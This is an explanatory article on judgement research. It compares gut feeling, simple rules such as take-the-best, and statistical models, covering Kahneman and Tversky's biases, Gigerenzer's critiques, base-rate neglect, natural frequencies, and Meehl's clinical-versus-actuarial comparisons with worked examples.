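# Gut feeling, simple rules and statistical models: when each gives the better judgement

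## What do gut feeling, simple rule and statistical model mean here?

Research on judgement deals with how people estimate things they cannot yet know, such as whether a patient will recover, a firm will go bankrupt or an applicant will do well on a course. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists, economists and statisticians have compared several ways of making such estimates. People can go by an impression, follow a short rule such as taking the applicant with the better grades, or fit a statistical model to records of past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that impressions go wrong in regular ways, and researchers who follow them tend to recommend formulas. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that very short rules can predict better than elaborate statistics, and Gigerenzer defends gut feeling as a form of intelligence.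 How far the two positions conflict depends a good deal on what "gut feeling", "simple rule" and "statistical model" mean.

### Two applicants for one place

Suppose a department has one place left on a course and two applicants, Anna and Ben. It has their school grades, their scores on an entrance test, and an interviewer's rating of each after a short talk. Each of these is a *cue*, a piece of information used to predict something else. The *criterion* is what the department wants to predict, such as an applicant's average mark at the end of the first year. The department must be able to look it up later to check whether a prediction was good.

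The figures below are invented and use the same scale for every cue. Zero is the average applicant, and +1 is one standard deviation above average, a level that about one applicant in six exceeds.

| | Grades | Test | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The interviewer reads both files, thinks back to both conversations and feels that Ben is the stronger candidate. If asked why, the interviewer can mention Ben's quick answers, but cannot say how much weight the conversation got relative to the grades. Psychologists call combining information in one's head *clinical judgement*. The term comes from early studies of clinical psychologists, but it also applies to a bank's loan officer.

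One simple rule is to choose the applicant with the higher grades, using the test only if the grades tie and the interview only if the test ties too. Under this rule, Anna gets the place. It follows the pattern of take-the-best, the best-known rule from Gigerenzer's group. Another simple rule, tallying, is to count the cues that favour each applicant, which gives Ben the place by two cues to one.

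The statistical model most often used in this research is the *linear model*, which multiplies each cue by a number, its *weight*, and adds the results. With weights of 0.6 for grades, 0.3 for the test and 0.1 for the interview, Anna scores 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.40 and Ben scores 0 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, so the model ranks Anna slightly higher. The weights usually come from *regression*, a procedure that uses the records of past students to find the weights whose predictions are closest to the actual marks (strictly, those with the smallest sum of squared errors). One can also skip regression and give every cue a weight of 1, in which case Ben scores 2.0 and Anna scores 0.

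Two simple rules disagree here, and one of them picks the same person as the regression, so calling a rule simple doesn't tell you which person it will pick. The tie-breaking rule, the count and the weighted sum all give the same answer whoever applies them, which makes them *mechanical prediction*, whether or not a computer is involved. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a rule of this kind that the psychology department at the University of Oregon once used to screen applicants for graduate study. The rule added the average score on the standard admission test to a hundred times the grade average. The department published the formula, so applicants could work out their chances before paying the fee.

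"Clinical" and "mechanical" describe how information is combined, not how it is collected. An interview collects information, and the interviewer's rating can go into a formula like any other cue, as it did in the example. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, cited by Dawes and colleagues, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, on nine features and gave an overall rating of severity. The pathologists collected useful information but combined it poorly. Their overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined their nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well.

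*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports a real version of the admissions problem. In the first study, 76 undergraduates each interviewed a fellow student for twenty minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for a given semester. The interviewers also saw the student's earlier grade average and were told it was the best single predictor available. Accuracy was measured as a correlation, which is 1 when predictions and results rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Earlier grades alone correlated .65 with the results. The participants' predictions correlated .61 for students they had not interviewed and only .31 for those they had. These results need some caution because there were only seven semester averages to predict, and the .31 includes some interviews in which the interviewee secretly gave random answers (ordinary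 interviews alone gave .29). In a second study, which used other students' grades, interviewing made almost no difference to accuracy, so that study gives weaker evidence that interviews do harm and no evidence that they help.

### Old cases and new ones

A regression looks better than it should on the students it was built from, because it chooses the weights that best fit their marks, including any chance patterns. Suppose the department has records of only thirteen past students, and the three cues have nothing to do with the marks. Some cues will still line up with the marks by chance; perhaps two lively interviewees happened to do well. Dawes and colleagues describe a correction for this. With *k* cues and *n* past cases, a regression on pure noise accounts on average for a share *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in the criterion. Here that is 3/12, so the cues would seem to explain a quarter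 of the variation in marks. With 301 students the share falls to 1%. The correction subtracts this chance share from the share the regression achieved, then divides by one minus the chance share. A formula that accounts for 40% of the variation among thirteen students then drops to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%.

*Fitting* is a model's accuracy on the cases used to build it, and *prediction* is its accuracy on new cases. An admissions office needs only prediction, since it already knows how last year's students did. Prediction can be measured directly by holding back some past students, building the formula on the rest and scoring it on those held back. Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who started the systematic comparison of experts with formulas in 1954, made a safeguard of this kind a ground rule. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, complains that testing on fresh data is routine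 in machine learning but not in economics.

Thirteen students are too few, and more records would help, but no number of records would show whether the course will get a new examiner or Anna will fall ill. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk* from *uncertainty*. Under risk, as in roulette, one knows every possible outcome and its probability. Under uncertainty one does not. Gigerenzer reserves the word "uncertainty" for the hardest case, in which nobody can even list what might happen, while Tversky and Kahneman also used it for gambles with known odds. The difference matters a great deal to Gigerenzer because under risk one can calculate the best choice, so a shortcut can at most equal it. Under uncertainty no such calculation is possible, and the only fair test of a method is its record on new cases.

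### Two traditions with one ancestor

Both schools draw on Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows all the options, can put a value on every outcome and computes which option is best. He saw no evidence that people make such computations in choices of any complexity, and wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power they actually have. One of his examples is a house seller who receives offers one at a time. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and can take an offer that reaches it without knowing what later buyers would pay. Another is chess, where eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, Simon cut the number worth examining to fewer than a hundred in two games he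 tried. He later named this kind of rationality *bounded rationality*. According to Gigerenzer, who is a party to the dispute, economists then took the term to mean optimising under constraints, while researchers on bias took it to mean irrationality.

The heuristics-and-biases tradition began when Kahneman and Tversky started working together in 1969, but its scepticism goes back to Meehl. Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955 while he was assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each candidate, but figures from officer school showed that the assessments predicted next to nothing. He tells the story in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a paper he wrote with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how well fire commanders decide. In this tradition, a *heuristic* is a shortcut the mind takes unprompted, replacing a hard question with an easy one.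 Told that a student called Julie read fluently at four, most people guess a final grade average about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is a poor guide to grades. In the admissions office, "how well will Ben do?" becomes "how well did Ben come across?" Kahneman and Tversky always said that such shortcuts mostly serve people well, but they studied the errors.

The fast-and-frugal tradition began in the 1990s in Gigerenzer's research group, which was later based at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In this tradition, a heuristic is a procedure one could write on a card, specifying which cue to look at first, when to stop looking and how to decide. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) illustrate it with a rule for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk. The rule has at most three yes-or-no questions, including whether the patient is over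 62.5 years old, and can end after the first. It is fast because it takes hardly any computation and frugal because it needs so little information. It is also explicit enough to be tested and shown to be wrong. Gigerenzer's main complaint about Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics is that they are labels too vague to test. Kahneman and Tversky replied that psychology need not begin with exact models of the process. In the admissions case, a heuristic in either sense is a simple way of judging that uses only part of the information. The two schools differ over whether one has to be able to spell it out.

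### What counts as intuition

For Kahneman and Klein, intuitive judgements come to mind on their own, and the person is not aware of the cues that prompted them. They belong to what many psychologists call System 1, which is automatic and nearly effortless, while System 2 is deliberate. Some intuitions come from long practice. For these, Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", the way one recognises tiredness in a friend's voice. Others come from answering an easy question in place of a hard one. Both kinds feel the same to the person, and confidence is a poor guide to which kind an intuition is.

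Gigerenzer (2008), in *Gut Feelings*, defined a gut feeling as a judgement that appears quickly, whose underlying process we do not fully know, and that is strong enough to act upon. Gigerenzer (2023), in *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, adds that it must rest on long experience. This excludes a first-time interviewer's hunch about Ben, which Kahneman would count as intuition. It also excludes students' quick answers to puzzles they have never met, which make up much of the evidence against intuition. The choice of definition therefore settles some of the dispute before anyone looks at data. The wider sense, a judgement that comes quickly and whose reasons the person cannot fully state, is more useful for comparisons because it leaves open whether the feeling is any good.

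Heuristics and intuition are different things, though official advice often conflates them. The National Academies' *Helpful Shortcut or Harmful Bias?* (2026), a guide to decision-making, treats gut instinct, System 1 and heuristics as more or less the same. But an office that prints "rank by grades, break ties by test score" on its forms is using a heuristic deliberately. Gigerenzer points out that people can apply the same rule knowingly or without noticing it.

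### Three comparisons

When researchers compare an expert with a formula, they ideally give both the same information and ask which combines it better. Meehl reviewed about twenty such studies in 1954 and found that the formula did better in almost every one. Any mechanical procedure counts as a formula in this comparison, whether it is a regression, a single cue or take-the-best.

Comparisons of simple and complex formulas involve no human judge. Researchers run, say, take-the-best and a regression on the same records, then score both on cases they held back. The finding that leaving out information can improve a prediction comes from these comparisons.

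How people decide has to be observed, and a rule can work well even if nobody uses it. Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan, in *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations*, call research on which rules people use descriptive and research on when a rule works prescriptive. What people prefer can differ greatly from what works. In the third study by Dana and colleagues, for example, participants preferred an interview with random answers to no interview at all.

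The claim that numbers beat gut feeling compares experts with formulas, while the claim that simple cues beat statistics compares two kinds of formula. Both can be true of the same admissions office. Ranking by grades might predict best, a regression on a dozen cues somewhat worse, and the interviewer worst of all. So the success of simple rules doesn't show that the interviewer should trust the feeling about Ben. The feeling would also have to come from a good simple rule that puts the right cue first. Gigerenzer holds that intuition is the unconscious use of heuristics, and he may be right, but an interviewer who picks Ben could be following a one-cue rule that uses the interview instead of grades.

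## Are people's rules of thumb a source of error?

The interviewer's good feeling about Ben is the sort of judgement that Tversky and Kahneman (1974) tried to explain in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They proposed that people estimate probabilities and quantities using three shortcuts, which they named availability, anchoring and representativeness. Nearly the whole article is about how these shortcuts go wrong.

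A prediction about Ben is wrong if his marks turn out differently. In several of the best-known experiments, however, the experimenters made up the people, so there is no real outcome to check an answer against. Instead, an answer counts as an error when it breaks a rule of probability. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is a fair test.

### Three shortcuts

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought the famous group was larger. A difference of one name is hard to notice, but guessing would have split the answers about evenly.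 Another 86 listeners wrote down the names they remembered. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others, which fits the idea that people judged by what they could remember.

A second study in the same paper looks weaker today. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the study in 1998, they found no such systematic bias. Gigerenzer wrote in 2024 that theirs was still the only attempt to repeat it. By the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place, and all five test letters were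 among them. Someone who correctly assumed that most consonants are more common in first place would therefore have got every question wrong.

Anchoring means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. In the 1974 article, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, although the number was obviously arbitrary. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The article does not report group sizes for this experiment. In a similar experiment in the 1973 paper, 87 students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, and 114 others estimated the same product written from 1 up to 8. The first few steps give a larger number in the descending version, and its median estimate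 was also higher, at 2,250 compared with 512.

Representativeness means judging how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much they resemble its typical member. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 171 people the same five personality sketches and asked them to estimate the probability that each man described was an engineer. Eighty-five of them read that the sketches had been drawn at random from a file on 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, while the other 86 read that the file held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One sketch described Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

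Nobody can say exactly how much the puzzles should count, but the experiment works without that figure. Bayes's rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by a factor for how much more typical the sketch is of engineers than of lawyers. That factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides the second group's odds by the first's, leaving (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44. If a sketch left the first group at even odds, a probability of 50%, the second group should have said 5.44 to 1, or about 84%. The average estimates were 50% and 55%.

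The share of engineers in the file is the *base rate*, and giving it too little weight is *base-rate neglect*. The participants understood base rates. When they knew nothing about a man, they correctly answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But they neglected the base rate for "Dick", whose sketch described him only as able, motivated and well liked. Although this was no help in guessing his job, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

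The same paper has a second example with better-informed judges. In it, 114 graduate students of psychology read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, rather mechanical young man who liked science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each one. Their ranking correlated .97 with another group's ranking of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students did this despite distrusting the sketch, which supposedly came from a kind of personality test that they expected to give a correct first guess only 23% of the time.

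Resemblance takes no account of sample size either. In the 1974 article, 95 undergraduates considered a hospital with about 45 births a day and another with about 15, and said which would have more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Small samples swing more, so the answer is the small hospital. Only 21 chose it, while 53 expected no real difference. (In 1971 the two authors had found a similar faith in small samples among research psychologists.)

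Gigerenzer objects that the engineer experiment misled its participants, who read that the sketches were drawn at random from the file when the experimenters had written them. Someone who doubts that the draw was random has less reason to use the base rate. In 1988 Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let people draw the descriptions from a real urn, and base-rate neglect largely disappeared. This is good evidence that people can use base rates when they have watched the sampling. It is weaker evidence that they will use a base rate they read in a report, which is how most doctors and admissions officers get theirs.

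### One mammogram, worked twice

Base-rate neglect has real consequences in medical testing. According to *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and physicians in 1978 how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was 95%. Eleven gave the correct answer, about 2%.

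*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a similar problem about breast cancer. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have the disease. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman who has the disease and 9.6% for a woman who does not. When David Eddy informally surveyed physicians on how probable it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer, about 95 in 100 answered between 70% and 80%.

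When the problem is given in percentages, the share of all women who are ill and test positive is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The share who are healthy and test positive is 0.99 × 0.096, or about 0.095. The probability that a woman who tests positive is ill is therefore 0.008/(0.008 + 0.095), or 7.8%.

If ten women in a group of 1,000 have breast cancer, eight of those ten will test positive, and so will about 95 of the 990 healthy women. So about 103 women have a positive result, and eight of them have cancer. Eight in 103 is again 7.8%, but this time the reader only has to add and divide.

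Counts like these are called *natural frequencies*. They are easier to reason with because they already include the base rate. The figure of 80% describes only the women who are ill and would be the same if the disease were ten times as common, so one has to multiply by the base rate. The count of eight women already reflects it, because the number is small only because few women were ill. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 patients and remembers how many with a certain symptom turned out to have a disease. She can ignore the base rate without harm because she doesn't need it. They argue that human minds evolved to learn from cases met one by one, and that percentages are a recent invention.

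In experiments, people without statistical training reached up to half of their answers by Bayes's rule when the problem was stated in counts rather than probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians improved as well. On the mammography problem, 8% came close to the right answer when given probabilities and 46% when given counts, so more than half still got it wrong with counts. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) extended the finding beyond the simplest problems.

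Later work confirms that counts help, but makes the advantage look less dependable. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, describe a 2017 meta-analysis in which Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled earlier studies. It found robust evidence that counts help, but very large differences between studies. In one, midwives gave no correct answers to a screening question about Down syndrome that used counts. In another, almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples. Sirota and colleagues suspected that the wording mattered, and ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. Counts beat probabilities only when the text was clearer than usual. One unclear sentence was "12 of every 15 such women will have a positive result". The clearer version identified the 15 women, then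 described a further 799 who would test positive "in addition to those 12".

That result is a problem for the evolutionary explanation, since a mind that evolved to handle counts should not need so much help with the wording around them. The rival explanation is that counts help because they show that one group is part of another, as the eight ill women are part of the 103 with positive tests. If so, other formats that make this clear should also help, and Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found in 2001 that chances worded this way did. Under either explanation, the practical advice is to use counts. Gigerenzer reports that about 80% of some 1,000 gynaecologists in his training courses could not at first interpret a positive mammogram, and that almost all of them could after an hour with counts.

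### Linda

The most famous of these problems describes a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second was chosen by 85% of them, but it cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. A conjunction is a statement that joins two others with "and".

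Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people err because they read the plain "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". They had 119 people rate each statement separately on a scale from 1 to 9, where the contrast should matter less, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 people still erred. Of 60 people asked which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Physicians ranking a patient's likely symptoms put a pair of symptoms above one member of the pair in 91% of cases on average. Only 2 of the 62 physicians checked had taken a single listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

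Gigerenzer objects to the word "probable". In everyday speech it can mean plausible or well supported by the evidence, and in that sense the feminist bank teller is a good answer. Klaus Fiedler in 1988, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer in 1999, found that the fallacy largely disappears when people are asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

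Tversky and Kahneman had already found a very similar effect. Their 1983 paper includes a question about a health survey of men in British Columbia. When 147 students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the survey covered 100 men and the question was "how many", only 25% of 117 students did. The paper also gives the nesting explanation, that thinking of individual men makes it easy to see one class inside another. Misreading "probable" cannot explain the errors in the percentage version, which asked about a group of men rather than a single event and did not use the word.

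Another of their experiments seems even harder to explain away. People bet on which sequence of colours would come up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence looks more typical of the die, but it can never turn up without the shorter one turning up too. The researchers never mentioned probability. Of 125 students playing for a real $25, 65% bet on the longer sequence. As in the Linda problem, few people noticed that one option could not happen without the other. When another 88 students read the arguments for both sequences, 76% accepted the correct argument, which favoured the shorter one.

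### The exchange of 1996

By then the dispute had become personal. In February 1990 Gigerenzer had lectured in Tversky's department at Stanford on how to make cognitive illusions disappear. He later read in Michael Lewis's book about Kahneman and Tversky that Tversky had wanted to "destroy him". In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky published a reply to him in *Psychological Review*, and the journal printed his answer. Most of what follows about the reply comes from Gigerenzer's account.

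Gigerenzer first disputed with Kahneman and Tversky whether the laws of probability apply to single cases. For a frequentist, someone who takes a probability to be how often something happens in a long series, there is no probability that Linda is a bank teller, because she either is or isn't. Gigerenzer pointed out that eminent statisticians such as Jerzy Neyman held this view, so an experimenter who scores answers about Linda against the rules of probability takes sides in an open question and calls the other side biased. He was willing to let people give probabilities for single events, but objected to making it compulsory. Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism" and kept their norms.

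Kahneman and Tversky's best defence is in their 1983 paper. They concede there that a single event often has no one correct probability, because people know different things. But probability theory does limit how one person's judgements can fit together, and the conjunction rule is the weakest of those limits. It also holds in several rival theories of belief that reject ordinary probability. Kahneman and Tversky therefore seem to have the stronger argument about Linda, and the die problem supports it without relying on a single event, which a frequentist could object to. Gigerenzer's point about base rates is stronger. The sketch of Tom W. did not explain how he had been picked, and Bayes's rule cannot determine which base rate is relevant until that is known.

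The second argument was over Gigerenzer's complaint that a label such as "representativeness" is too vague to test, because it does not specify when people will use the shortcut. Gigerenzer recalls Tversky saying publicly after the Stanford talk that he had no theory, only empirical generalisations. The 1996 reply compared representativeness with the laws of grouping in Gestalt psychology, such as the tendency to see similar things as belonging together, which were also useful before anyone could specify them exactly.

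The complaint is partly unfair. In the Tom W. study, one group's judgements of similarity predicted another group's judgements of likelihood almost perfectly, though the two might not have matched. The 1973 paper on availability also reports an experiment in which the researchers predicted which shortcut people would use. Six players each draw a card from a deck in which five cards in six carry an X and the rest an O. Five X's and one O is the most common result, and it also looks most like the deck, so representativeness should lead people to the right answer. Of 82 people, 71 got it right. The researchers then presented the same problem as a diagram of X's and O's through which people trace paths. A path of only X's is the easiest to imagine, and only 13 of 73 people got the answer right. So the labels could support a forecast, and in this experiment one of the shortcuts led most people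 to the right answer. But the labels did not provide a procedure for computing the answer for a new personality sketch without first asking people how similar it seemed. Take-the-best can be run without asking people first, which is a large part of why Gigerenzer's group went on to build its own rules.

### Half full, half empty

In 2002 the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop, who named the dispute the "rationality wars", argued that the two sides agree on most of the facts once the rhetoric is set aside. Both think that people often judge well and sometimes badly, but one side stresses the successes and the other the errors. This seems about right for the experiments, since both sides found that stating problems as counts reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Gigerenzer still rejects this reconciliation because he thinks the question is what good reasoning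 is.

In 2018 he accused behavioural economists of a "bias bias", a habit of seeing biases where there are none. His 2024 retrospect lists framing, overconfidence and the hot hand among the supposed errors that other researchers have explained as reasonable behaviour. In framing, people respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions, but a speaker's choice between them usually carries a hint, and it is sensible to pick up the hint. He also gives citation counts gathered by Tomás Lejarraga and Ralph Hertwig. A 1967 review of 110 articles, which concluded that people are fairly good intuitive statisticians, had 479 citations by 2020, while Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article had more than 15,000. Some of that gap must come from how readable and how widely useful the 1974 article is, so the figures are better evidence of neglect of the older work than of prejudice.

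A difference in methods better explains why the verdict changed around 1970. In 1966 Tversky and Ward Edwards gave 24 people 1,000 trials each with a random device, about an hour's work, so that they could learn its behaviour. Tversky's later experiments with Kahneman were mostly written questions that took a few minutes and gave no feedback. Sirota and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, also describe people as good at updating probabilities from cases they have met but poor at updating them from a written summary. Kahneman himself later agreed with Klein that practice with good feedback can make intuition reliable. Both results can be true, and which one applies depends on whether a judge has experienced the cases or only read about them.

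Some findings described as cognitive biases are better supported than others. The best-known failures to replicate concern priming, the idea that a passing cue changes people's behaviour without their noticing. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues could not reproduce a well-known finding that people walk more slowly after handling words about old age. Kahneman, who had praised such work in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, admitted that he had trusted it too easily. Nudging, which changes how a choice looks to steer people past their biases, has a similar problem. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected a meta-analysis of 212 studies for journals' tendency to publish only successes, no benefit remained. Neither result affects the findings about Linda or the engineers, which do not depend on priming or nudging.

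Gigerenzer's last argument is that the errors may do little harm. With Hal Arkes and Hertwig, he searched more than a thousand articles on supposed biases for evidence that people who showed them earned less, had worse health or died sooner, and found none. This is weaker than it sounds, because an experimenter who spends five minutes asking a student about Linda cannot find out what the student earns. Judgements that researchers can later check against an outcome, such as the grade predictions that Dana and colleagues collected, are a better place to look for harm.

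## Does a formula predict better than an expert?

Parole boards, admissions offices and hospitals make predictions that can be checked later. By the 1940s psychologists had enough records of such predictions to ask whether a formula would have done better. Meehl collected the comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He came to psychology through Freud and then trained under strict behaviourists at the University of Minnesota, so he knew both schools.

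Meehl asked whether clinical judgement is more accurate than an *actuarial* rule, a mechanical rule based on how often each outcome followed in past cases. As Recht (2025) restates it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the question covers only cases where someone has a fixed set of information about a person and must predict which of a few possible outcomes will happen, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. The expert must have at least the information that goes into the rule. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

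### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

The earliest comparison Meehl found was a study that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. Burgess had the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons, and he coded 21 facts about each man, including his offence, his age and whether he had held a job. He gave each man one point for every category he belonged to whose members had broken parole less often than average (Schuessler 1955, *Parole Prediction*). He then added up the points, so no factor counted for more than another. His published table covers 1,000 men, of whom 285 broke parole. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more did so, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

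Two prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases. Comparing their predictions with the formula's requires a cut-off, the number of points above which the formula predicts success. Recht uses ten, while the figures in Meehl's book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, correspond to seven.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
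|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Formula, cut-off at ten points | 86% | 51% |
| Formula, cut-off at seven points | 76% | 69% |

With the cut-off at ten, the formula equals or beats both psychiatrists in both columns. With the cut-off at seven, it is worse than either of them at predicting success and much better at predicting violation. The scores are the same in both cases, so the result depends partly on the choice of cut-off. The formula's task was also harder, because it made a prediction about every man, while the psychiatrists could set aside an unknown number as doubtful.

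The formula was not very good, though. Predicting that all 1,000 men would keep parole would have been right 715 times. The formula was right 722 times with the cut-off at ten and 757 times with the cut-off at seven, so at best it made about 15% fewer errors. In 1949, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made the same calculation for 22 published parole tables and found an average reduction of 16%.

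The tables also went out of date. Illinois made a new one in 1938 from 9,000 cases, but men paroled in 1939 and 1940 broke parole less often than it predicted at every score. Ohlin found that the state could keep the table usable by adjusting it every year to the latest results. Even so, prisoners, who were experts of another sort, did no better. In 1934 Ferris Laune had asked several of them for their hunches about 150 fellow inmates. Around 1950, Ohlin and Richard Lawrence were able to check 110 of these hunches and found them slightly less accurate than Burgess's method. Neither was much better than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

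### Counting the studies

In all but one of Meehl's twenty or so comparisons, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The exception should have counted as a tie but was misclassified because of a statistical mistake, as Grove and Meehl explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

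One of the studies resembles the admissions problem. Theodore Sarbin had a clerk predict the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota students from their school rank and an aptitude score, using weights from an earlier class. Five counsellors predicted the same grades from those two numbers plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. The counsellors' predictions correlated .69 with the grades of the 89 women, and the clerk's correlated .70. For the 73 men, the counsellors' correlation was .35 and the clerk's was .45. Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant, but Meehl did not in 1954, and with so few students a gap of that size could easily be chance. The extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

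Meehl was cautious about generalizing this finding, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. He also knew little about the clinicians' skill, and some researchers had tested a formula on the same cases they used to build it.

William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger count in 2000. They collected 136 studies, with 617 comparisons, that covered medical diagnosis, job training, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. They left out any study in which the experts and the formula had judged different people, or in which the experts could skip the hard cases. The formula never had more information than the expert, and in most studies it had less. For each study the researchers took the median difference in accuracy and called it a tie unless it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or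 between correlations of .50 and .57. The formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in eight, and the other 64 were ties.

Grove's team had hoped to find areas in which experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. More training or experience made almost no difference to how experts compared with the formula. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count in the formula's favour because formulas cost less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. On accuracy alone, formulas do clearly better about half the time and seldom do worse.

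Two later reviews covered particular fields. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) studied predictions by mental-health practitioners, and formulas were about 13% more accurate in their most carefully selected set, which had 48 comparisons. Nathan Kuncel and three colleagues (2013) pooled studies of how employers and universities combine what they know about applicants. Predictions of job performance correlated .44 with actual performance when a formula combined the information and .28 when people did. For students' grades, the correlations were .58 and .48. Many of the people making these judgements knew the job and the organisation well, so unfamiliarity does not explain the gap.

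### Doctors do better

The experts' record is much better in medicine. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviewed 41 studies in which clinicians and a statistical model both predicted what would happen to patients. Most of the studies measured accuracy by the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). When the outcome is death, the AUC is the probability that the model or clinician gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the two correctly gives 1. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, so the models ranked about two more pairs of patients in a hundred correctly.

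The table compares this review with the two broader ones. It gives the share of comparisons that went each way.

| | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, health and behaviour | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, mental health | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, medical prognosis | 25% | 47% | 28% |

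The medical figures are weak evidence. The reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or analysis could have distorted the results. They also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a small study could easily produce a tie. The 124 comparisons in the table came from only 29 studies.

The AUC also measures only whether someone ranks patients correctly. A doctor whose estimates are all twice the true risk will have the same AUC as a doctor who gets every risk right. Agreement between the stated risks and what happens is called *calibration*, and in the four studies that compared it, the models did better. Calibration matters to a patient deciding whether to accept a 10% risk of dying, because being told 20% could change the decision.

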